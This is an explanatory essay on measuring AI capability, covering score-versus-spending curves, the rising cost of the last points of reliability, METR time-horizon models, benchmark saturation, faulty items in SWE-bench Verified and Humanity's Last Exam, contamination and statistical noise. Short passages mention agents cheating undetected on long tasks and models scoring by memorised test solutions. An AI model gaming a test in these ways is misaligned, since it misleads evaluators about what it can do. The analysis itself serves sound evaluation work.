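METR describes several ways to reduce a curve of score against spending to one number. One is to take the score at a fixed level of spending. Another is to take the score at the point where the curve flattens, but a curve that keeps rising has no such point. A third is to assign the score a dollar value and subtract the cost, with each model run at its own best budget. On APEX-Accounting's largest budget, Claude Fable 5 used an average of $32.36 per run and Muse Spark used $5.25. Fable scored 3.3 points higher and cost about $27 more per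 run, or about $8 per point, so the better choice depends on whether a point on such a task is worth that much.

A stricter test of ability is whether a model uses extra tokens better than it would by starting again from scratch. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) derives the gain from starting again. If one group has one independent attempt and another has ten, the best of the 11 is equally likely to be any of them, so the larger group wins with a probability of 10/11. On the Elo scale used in chess, odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points. Starting again therefore gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task.

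Four coding agents worked on 14 open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Their solutions kept improving throughout. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so they were using their earlier work well. At the largest budgets, all four gained less in the combined results, and fresh starts would have been a better use of the tokens. Using more tokens can thus raise a score long after the model has stopped benefiting much from a longer run.

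But Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that token use can also rise because models are completing larger tasks, which take people longer too. If a new model completes tasks twice as long for twice the cost, its cost relative to human work has not changed. Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only where that ratio rises, and suspects that such scaling accounted for a minority of the progress in 2025.

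McFadyen and colleagues propose reporting the whole score curve and comparing generations of models at matched budgets, over a wide range and under the same rules for feedback and attempts. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also argues for curves instead of single numbers. Matching budgets largely answers the objection, because two models with the same budget differ in how they use it. With the whole curve, readers can look at the part that matters to them. For example, the high end indicates what a well-funded attacker might achieve, and the low end what almost anyone could afford.

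Matching budgets still requires a choice of unit. Equal numbers of tokens can cost very different amounts, so Benchek and colleagues set their limits in dollars. But prices change while the models stay the same. It also matters whether a model is told its limit. Benchek and colleagues tried three models without a cap, and all three scored slightly lower than with a cap of 5 million tokens. They think a visible limit makes a model more likely to commit to an answer. McFadyen and colleagues read their small-budget scores from the early part of long runs, and a model told to finish within 64,000 tokens might have worked faster. If so, their curves start too low and overstate how much the extra tokens added.

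## Why the last increment can cost more than all earlier gains

Raising a score from 90 to 95 per cent can take more resources than reaching 90 per cent did. The comparison may differ for training compute, inference compute, human effort and calendar time. For example, if the last five points take ten times as much training compute, but the developer's computing budget grows tenfold a year, the developer still gains them within a year.

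The claim is that halving a small error rate takes more of a given resource than all earlier progress did. Halvings measure progress better than percentage points here, because a model with a 5 per cent error rate has only five points left to gain.

### When the last halving costs more than everything before it

Suppose the odds of success grow as a power of the resources R:

p / (1 − p) = (R / R₅₀)^k

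Here p is the score and R₅₀ is the amount of resources that gives a score of 50 per cent. When the error rate is small, the odds are roughly 1 divided by the error rate. Halving the error therefore doubles the odds, which multiplies R by 2^(1/k). The extra resources needed are 2^(1/k) − 1 times those already used, so they exceed the earlier total exactly when k is below 1. With k = 0.5, the developer needs four times the resources in total, so the last halving takes three times as much as all earlier progress. With k = 2, the total is only 1.4 times as large.

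The table gives the resources needed for each score, in multiples of R₅₀.

| Score (%) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 90 | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| 95 | 361 | 19 | 4.4 |
| 99 | 9,801 | 99 | 9.9 |
| 99.9 | about 1 million | 999 | 32 |

With k = 0.5, going from 90 to 95 per cent takes 280 units, compared with 81 for everything before. With k = 2 it takes 1.4 units, less than half of the 3 already spent. Near the top, each further point costs more than the last in all three columns, so rising costs per point do not show that k is below 1. (At an error rate of 10 per cent, the approximation is slightly off, and the claim holds for k up to 1.08.)

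This derivation treats R as a running total, which suits human effort. A developer who trains each new model from scratch pays the full amount again, but the threshold stays the same. If each training run costs m times as much as the one before, all the runs so far cost at most m/(m − 1) times as much as the latest one. The next run costs more than all of them together if m is above 2, which again means k is below 1. Users pay for inference compute on every task, so its total cost also depends on the number of tasks.

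### Why the remaining errors are expensive

A small k can come from a long tail of unusual items. If each item needs a certain amount of resources, the formula implies that the share of items needing more than R falls roughly as R^(−k). With k = 0.5, the hardest item in a thousand needs about a million times as much as a typical one. When k is 1 or less, the average requirement has no finite value, and a few extreme items account for most of the resources needed for any large test. The earlier logistic formula also links a small k to unusual items. If ability grows with the logarithm of resources, k is proportional to the benchmark's slope, so a test with very varied items has a small k.

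The items that remain unsolved are the ones that current methods handle worst. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance per attempt of solving each item in nine tenths of a test and a 1 per cent chance on each of the rest, and a checker recognises any correct answer. Ten attempts per item bring the score to about 91 per cent. Halving the remaining errors takes 68 more attempts per item, because nearly all the unsolved items are those with a 1 per cent chance. Benchmark makers strengthen this effect when they reject questions that current models can answer, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did.

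Long tasks pose another difficulty if any error is fatal. To complete a task of 1,000 steps 99 per cent of the time, an agent can make only about one error per 100,000 steps. Halving the failure rate then means halving an error rate that is already tiny. An agent that notices and repairs its own errors avoids much of this difficulty.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

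success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here t is the human working time of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50 per cent time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

The model predicts the horizon at any success rate as a fraction of the 50 per cent horizon. The fraction is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 at 80 per cent, about a seventh at 90 per cent, and about a seventieth at 99 per cent. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, divides the horizon by ten. Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough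 to the predicted 0.32, given the noise.

Ord also calculated that if the half-life doubles every seven months, the 99 per cent horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon does, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes two more years. METR's January 2026 update estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, which would shorten the wait for each further nine to about 14 months.

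### The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons

Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit the model of a constant failure rate. METR put its 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would have given an 80 per cent horizon of 1 hour 33 minutes. Opus 4.5's success rate therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies, with more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones.

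In a research note, METR (2026) models the odds of success as (h/t)^β, where a smaller β means a flatter curve. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58, compared with 1.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Hamilton (2026) tried a third curve, the Weibull curve from survival analysis, in which the failure rate can change during a task:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ reflects the overall failure rate. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant-rate model, and a lower κ means the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. The best models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and people were at about 0.37. This convinced Ord, who withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* but remained puzzled by Opus 4.5. Matching both of its horizons exactly would require a κ of about 0.48, yet Hamilton's estimate for it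 was similar to those for other models.

The choice of curve matters little near 50 per cent reliability but a great deal at high reliability. The next table extends each curve for Opus 4.5. The half-life model uses only the 50 per cent horizon, while the other two curves pass through both of METR's figures.

| Success rate | Half-life model | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
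| 80% | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min | 6 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

Raising the success rate on a given task from 80 to 99 per cent requires the 50 per cent horizon to grow about 240-fold on METR's curve, but only 22-fold on the half-life model. With a doubling time of 131 days, that growth would take almost three years on METR's curve and about 19 months on the half-life model. There is not enough data to tell which is right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

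A flat curve can appear even if every task has a constant failure rate, as long as some tasks are riskier per minute than others, as Ord noted in 2025. It therefore does not show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 16 hours. The combined 50 per cent horizon is 3 hours and the 80 per cent horizon is 40 minutes, whereas a single half-life of 3 hours would give an 80 per cent horizon of 58 minutes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such a mixture can produce any curve of METR's form whose 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon, including the curve for Opus 4.5. The same curve is even compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task.

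Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If the failure rate is constant on each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate falls during a task, the two one-hour successes should be less likely than the single two-hour success. Zhao applied this test to METR's data, and it did not clearly indicate a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, it pointed to a rising rate. This result depends on tasks of every length having the same mix of difficulty, and it may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how human times were obtained.

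Tasks of similar length can differ a lot in how reliably an agent completes them. METR reports that, on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had had a 50 per cent chance of success on every run, all six runs would have had the same result on only about one task in 32. Many of the failures behind a 50 per cent horizon therefore occur on tasks that the agent cannot do, and making it more careful would not fix them.

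Some of the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons comes from how METR fits the curve. METR found in a research note that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, raising the 50 per cent horizon and lowering the 80 per cent horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The gap shrank from about tenfold to about fourfold. Errors in the human completion times also widen the gap, and METR's rough correction for them leaves it at sixfold.

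The estimates for Opus 4.5 are also imprecise. When METR (2026) added tasks to its test, the model's 50 per cent horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under 3 hours to over 12. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Undetected cheating on long tasks would raise the 50 per cent horizon more than the 80 per cent one, because the 80 per cent horizon depends more on short tasks.

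The gap is also a poor guide to the rate of progress. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, but the two doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 and 207 days, so the 80 per cent horizon trailed the other by a nearly constant time.

### What o3 paid for its last points

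The best-known measured case is OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results at two levels of inference compute. With 6 samples per task, o3 scored 75.7 per cent on 100 private tasks, at an estimated $26 per task. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5 per cent, at $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the puzzles.

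The larger setting used 172 times as much compute and removed about half the errors. The odds of success rose from 3.1 to 7, so k was about 0.16. On 400 public tasks, the scores were 82.8 and 91.5 per cent, which give a similar k. If the trend had continued, the next halving of the error rate would have cost more than half a million dollars per task.

All of the extra compute went into more samples from the same model, which is an inefficient way to solve puzzles that the model rarely gets right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* shows the same flattening for other systems as their reasoning time increases. The December 2024 figures are for a preview version that differed from the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025.

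Later models solved the remaining puzzles far more cheaply, so nobody had to pay half a million dollars per task. In November 2026, AnotherWrapper, a site that collects scores and prices, listed a top ARC-AGI-1 score of 98.5 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tested the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent. Three models share the top score, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which costs $3.75 per million output tokens. The site doesn't list a cost per task, but even a task that took a million output tokens would cost less than a thousandth of the cost per task of o3's larger setting.

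Current models still differ in how much they gain from a larger budget. In bookkeeping tests by Benchek and colleagues, raising the limit from $1 to $50 per task produced gains that imply a k of nearly 0.6 for Claude Fable 5 but only about 0.05 for Muse Spark 1.1, which left most of the larger budget unspent. Both values describe the middle of the score range, and k may well be lower near the top.

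Fogelson and colleagues derive a similarly steep requirement for training compute. If the error rate falls in proportion to a model's loss, and loss falls with compute as in a well-known 2022 study of scaling, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, which corresponds to a k of 0.15. The match with o3 is a coincidence, because o3's extra compute was used for answering rather than training.

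### Equal work for each nine

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, describes reliability as a "march of nines", in which each further nine takes the same amount of work. Going from 90 to 99 per cent then takes as much work as getting to 90, and so does going from 99 to 99.9. The third nine therefore takes half as much work as the first two together, and the tenth adds only a ninth to the total. Under this rule, no nine takes more work than all the earlier ones combined, but later nines still feel like a lot of work for the gain, because the first added 90 points and the third adds only 0.9.

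If error follows a power law with exponent k, each additional nine instead multiplies the required resources by 10^(1/k). This factor is 100 when k is 0.5, and about 3 million using Fogelson and colleagues' estimate for training compute.

The two rules can both hold if work means time and the resource is compute. When compute grows by a constant factor each year, steps that need the same multiple of compute take the same time. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, a step that needs four times the compute takes one year and a step that needs 16 times takes two, regardless of how much is already being spent.

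If a company's spending grows fourfold each year, each year costs about three times as much as all earlier years combined. The company can then truthfully report that its latest gain cost more than all its earlier gains, even if the latest gain was no harder to achieve.

Human effort is harder to measure, but METR has estimated it for one project. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports an estimate of 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. If each 1 per cent gain continued to take 16 hours, every halving of the training time would take about 1,100 hours of work, the same pattern as the march of nines. METR calls the estimate very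 uncertain, and an average over the whole project cannot show whether later gains took more work than earlier ones.

### Cheaper ways to the top

All these calculations are for a fixed method. A new method changes R₅₀ or k, and a model that acquires one missing skill may solve most of a tail at once. That may help explain the fast rise in FrontierMath scores in 2026, though corrections to the benchmark's problems account for part of the rise.

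Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent and Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July 2026. OpenAI then reported 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. With o3's k of 0.16, going from 30.2 to 99.9 per cent would have taken about 10^21 times as much compute. OpenAI cannot have used that much, so most of the improvement must have come from better training or a better method of using the model.

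The price of reaching a score that models have already achieved also falls quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall 169-fold in two years, which is close to the 172-fold difference between o3's two settings. The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

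The first developer to reach 99 per cent pays the full price, but because prices fall, a user who waits a year may get the same score for a thirteenth of it. The expensive increment then moves to a higher score, so people can complain every year about the cost of the last points while the points they complained about earlier become cheap.

Redwood Research found a related counterexample in time horizons. It counted only runs that stayed below a given cost relative to human work, and the horizon still doubled about every three months, even under strict limits. Longer horizons therefore did not depend on paying ever more for each hour of human work replaced. The result is less certain if models mainly succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, as Redwood Research acknowledges they might.

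### When the last points matter

The last points are worth most when they let people stop checking. Suppose a company spends $5 to check an agent's work on a task, and an undetected mistake costs it $1,000 on average. At an error rate of 2 per cent, mistakes in unchecked work would cost $20 per task, so the company checks everything. At 1 per cent they would cost $10, which is still more than checking. Skipping the checks becomes cheaper only when the error rate falls below 0.5 per cent, so all the savings on checking come from the last half point of the success rate.

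In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected that the 50 per cent success rate used in METR's chart does not show whether models perform reliably. This is a fair warning about unsupervised use but a weaker argument about progress, since METR found that the length of tasks models can complete grew just as fast when measured at 80 per cent success.

Small errors also matter when a task has many steps. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time, so this engineer has little to gain from improvements to a model that already succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, which becomes about ten times as long when the error rate per step falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent.

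The last points on a benchmark matter much less when wrong answers are easy to recognise, as with computer-checked proofs, because a low success rate then only means more attempts. They also matter little when the remaining items are unusual cases that users never encounter, or when the items are faulty and can't be answered correctly without cheating.

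## Why scores stall below 100 per cent

GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU in 2023, and the best models since then have scored only a few points higher. Scores can stall like this for several reasons. The models may have solved nearly every item that can be solved, the items they still fail may be faulty, the differences between models may be smaller than the noise in their scores, or the models may have stopped improving at the skill. Token limits and gaps in item difficulty, both covered earlier, can also flatten a curve. Different checks can tell these causes apart.

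| Cause | Check | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted test | Give old and new models a harder test of the same skill | New models do clearly better |
| Faulty items | Have experts examine the items that strong models fail | Many have wrong answer keys or missing information, and correcting them raises scores without retraining |
| Noise | Repeat the runs and add items | The order of the models changes, or a small lead becomes clear |
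| No progress in the skill | Give old and new models fresh, carefully checked, harder items and a large token budget | New models do no better |

MMLU scores stalled mostly because models had nearly exhausted the benchmark. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, lists GPQA Diamond scores that rose from 53.6 per cent for GPT-4o to 94.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro over roughly the period when MMLU scores hardly moved, so models were still getting better at difficult academic questions. Faulty items may also have contributed. The curve fitted to MMLU scores in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* levels off at 94 per cent, as it would if 6 per cent of the items were unanswerable, though a group of very hard items could have the same effect.

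Test makers responded to high scores by writing harder questions. The journal version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives scores above 90 per cent on MMLU as a reason for the new test. GPQA Diamond has since become saturated too, meaning that the best models score too close together near the top to be told apart. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its index on 4 September for this reason.

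### How faulty items lower the ceiling

Suppose 8 per cent of a test's items are faulty and every model is marked wrong on them. A perfect model then scores 92 per cent. When the best score rises from 88 to 90 per cent, errors on the valid items halve, from 4 to 2 per hundred test items. Total errors fall by only a sixth, from 12 to 10, because they include the 8 faulty items. In log-odds, the gain is 0.7 on the valid items and 0.2 on the whole test.

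The share of avoidable errors that a rise in score removes depends heavily on how many items are faulty. If 6 per cent are faulty, the same rise removes a third of these errors, and if 10 per cent are, it removes all of them. Near the ceiling, a reader therefore needs to know the share of faulty items about as precisely as the score.

Faults are also more common in tests built to be hard. Suppose 5 of every 100 questions submitted for a new benchmark have a wrong answer key, and current models can answer 80 per cent of the other 95. If the organisers keep only the questions on which the models' answers are marked wrong, they keep all 5 faulty questions but only 19 sound ones. Faulty questions then make up about 21 per cent of the test.

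### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a stall caused by faulty items. A model receives the description of a problem in an open-source Python project and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500 that seemed sound. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the stall was due to the models or the tasks.

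The auditors examined the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The audit did not cover the other 362, so the total number of faulty tasks may be higher.

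In about 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests require details that the description doesn't specify. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In about 26 tasks, the tests check for something outside the task described. In one of these, the original programmers had fixed three problems at once, but the description covers only one. The remaining 7 tasks have other faults.

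If all 82 tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be 83.6 per cent, and the leading models of early 2026 would have been within 3 points of it. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82 and count towards the model's score of 80.0 per cent, GPT-5.2 solved 369 of the other 418 tasks, or 88 per cent. About half of its 100 failures would then have been on tasks with no known fault, leaving room for improvement.

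The score later exceeded the supposed ceiling. Amin lists Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, at 87.6 per cent. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, the model must have passed at least 20 of the 82 faulty ones. It could have guessed what the tests required, or the solutions could have been in its training data.

### How contamination raises a score

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its projects, problem reports and fixes are all public. OpenAI found contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2. One task's tests require a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

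OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorised material on every task, with up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change for another task. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The experiment shows that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI also found that models are more likely to solve tasks that were in their training data, but it does not estimate how many points this adds.

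A simple formula shows how the score can rise. Let p be the share of items that a model can solve by itself and m the share whose answers it remembers. If the remembered items are of average difficulty,

score = p + m(1 − p).

A model with p = 70 per cent and m = 10 per cent scores 73. If its successor is no more capable but has memorised 20 per cent of the answers, it scores 76, an apparent gain of 3 points. On a hard test with p = 20 per cent, memorising 10 per cent of the answers adds 8 points. Memorisation helps most on items that a model could not otherwise solve, including faulty ones, and these items decide the order near the top of a leaderboard.

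New items of the same kind and difficulty reveal the difference, because the score on them falls back to p. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions for this purpose, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*.

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development, and it stopped reporting the score. The company had some interest in retiring the test, since its best model was 0.9 points behind Anthropic's, but outsiders can easily confirm the faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Still, OpenAI's conclusion goes further than the audit, which shows only that a gain of a few points could come from memory. Coding ability also continued to improve, with Claude Fable 5.2 later beating its predecessor by 14 points on FrontierSWE v2.

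OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same kind of questioning turned up fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix.

### Cleaning Humanity's Last Exam

Another remedy is to correct the test's faulty questions. The research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had wrong or misleading answers, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The experts who reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. A model that failed all the faulty questions could score at most about 71 per cent in these two subjects. The estimate does not cover the exam's other subjects, including mathematics.

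The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a corrected set of 1,000 questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on it and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 per cent, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The new set therefore separates strong models well, and even the better of these two still has considerable room to improve.

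HLE-Diamond scores cannot continue a chart of scores on the old exam. Artificial Analysis used to run the old exam's 2,158 questions without images, whereas HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images. A model that cannot read images receives only the text of those questions but is still graded on all 1,000. It cannot score above 73 per cent unless it answers some of them from the text alone.

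### When a lead is smaller than the noise

A benchmark is a sample from all the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would have produced a slightly different score. The usual 95 per cent margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the score and n is the number of items. For a score of 90 per cent, the margin is about 2.6 points either way on 500 items, the size of SWE-bench Verified. On 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond given in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, it is about 4.2 points.

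The margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is larger than for either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the margin is 3.7 points on 500 items and 5.9 on 198. Many reported leads are far too small to show which model is better. Claude Opus 4.5's lead of 0.9 points over GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, for example, is only four or five tasks.

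Comparisons are more precise when the models answer the same items, as they usually do. Suppose two models score 90 and 92 per cent on 500 items, a difference of 10 items. If the higher-scoring model solves 20 items that the other misses, and misses 10 that the other solves, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 items, so the lead could be chance. If the split is 12 to 2, the margin of error is about 7 items, and the lead is probably real. Total scores do not distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to publish results item by item.

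Repeating a test helps less, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck of which questions are on the test. A model that happens to do well on the subject of three unusual questions will benefit from them in every run.

Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam accounts for uncertainty in its rankings. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose 95 per cent intervals lie entirely above its own, so models that the test cannot separate often share a rank. This rule is cautious, avoiding false claims of a lead but missing some real ones. With margins of 2.6 points, it requires a lead of more than 5.2 points, although 3.7 would be enough if the errors were independent.

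### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of saturation. The researchers chose 60 benchmarks from the technical reports of major developers and recorded 14 properties of each, covering task design, data source and test format. They consider a benchmark saturated when it can no longer differentiate between the best models, and they measure this with an index based on how close the top scores are and how uncertain they are. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and 14 had an index of 0.9 or more, which they class as very high.

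This definition combines two of the four causes. A benchmark can have a high index either because the leading models have solved almost all of its items or because it has too few items to tell the models apart. Larger tests had lower indices, but that follows partly from the definition, since more items mean less uncertainty.

Older benchmarks were saturated more often: 54.5 per cent of those over 60 months old were saturated, compared with 42.9 per cent of those released in the past 24 months. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This advantage may only be temporary, as current models have nearly solved the first version of ARC-AGI, for example.

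Akhtar and colleagues found similar saturation in public and private benchmarks, but only 4 of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit from hiding the test data. If hiding the data cut the chance of saturation from 50 to 25 per cent, two or more of the four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. Hiding the data also protects only against contamination, so a private test still saturates when models learn the skill it measures.

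The paper's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, mentions five hypotheses and says that hiding test data "shows no protective effect". A later version lists six and reports no statistically meaningful difference between public and private tests. The later wording is more accurate, because four benchmarks are too few to establish that hiding test data has no effect.

### Getting more out of a saturated test

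Dropping the items that every strong model solves spreads scores out again. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt, a set of 70 research problems in physics, by removing the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 scores 71 per cent on the full set and 50 per cent on the hard subset. The gap between two models that solve all 30 grows by a factor of 1.75, but so does the noise from the other 40 problems, so the chart is easier to read while the evidence about which model is better stays the same.

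Stricter scoring can widen the gaps between models whose scores are high and close together. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on single attempts. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four related prompts. When a model had to succeed consistently across a family and across repeated runs, the same five scored between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent, which widened the range from 2 points to about 12. Part of that wider range is noise, because with only 136 families the margin of error at such scores is about 6 points.

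Of all the wrong answers, 73 per cent were on visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text. This kind of weakness could cause a real plateau in a skill, but researchers would need results from several generations of models on the same prompts to show that it has.

### A rule for replacing benchmarks

In May 2026 Amin proposed moving to another benchmark when the range of the five best models' scores on the old test, divided by their range on a newer one, falls below 0.2. Below that ratio, by Amin's rule, the old test no longer separates the models well enough. The top five on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other, while their scores on GPQA Diamond ranged over 9.1 points. The ratio is 0.14, low enough to call for a change under the rule.

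Choosing the models by their scores on the old test biases the ratio downwards, since the top five on any test will be fairly close together on it. But this bias is too small to explain how close the scores on SWE-bench Verified were. If 34 models had normally distributed scores on two equally informative tests, with the correlation of 0.72 that Amin found, the ratio would typically be about 0.6.

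A more serious weakness is that the rule ignores noise. The scores of five equally capable models with independent errors would typically span about 5 points on GPQA Diamond, so chance could account for much of the 9.1. Test settings also matter: with more inference compute, GPT-5.4's science score rose by 7.8 points relative to the score expected from its coding result. The index used by Akhtar and colleagues does allow for uncertainty, but it needs more information than two columns of published scores.

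The rule also gave little warning that the next test, GPQA Diamond, was close to saturation. The ratio for GPQA Diamond compared with Humanity's Last Exam was 0.34, well above the threshold of 0.2, just four months before Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated. A benchmark maker who waited for the ratio to reach the threshold might have had too little time to write a replacement.

Amin presents the rule as part of a theory of phase transitions borrowed from physics. Amin acknowledges that the evidence for the theory's newest transition comes from only four models, but the rule can be used without the theory. It gives a quick, free warning of a stall but cannot identify the cause. The remedy depends on the cause: an exhausted test needs harder items, a faulty one needs corrections, and a noisy one needs more items.

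## How composite indices combine uneven scores

A composite index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number, so that a stall on any single test, or a fault in it, matters less. Some indices average the scores, some rate models by how often they beat each other, and some estimate the ability that would best explain all the scores. The same jump or plateau can look quite different depending on the method.

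### Averages of staggered tests

The average of several S-curves can be close to a straight line. Suppose three benchmarks all have a slope of 1, with difficulties of −3, 0 and +3, and a model's ability rises from 0 to 5 in equal yearly steps.

| Ability | Easy test (%) | Medium test (%) | Hard test (%) | Average (%) | Gain in the year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 50.0 | 4.7 | 50.0 | – |
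| 1 | 98.2 | 73.1 | 11.9 | 61.1 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 26.9 | 71.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 95.3 | 50.0 | 81.7 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 73.1 | 90.4 | 8.7 |
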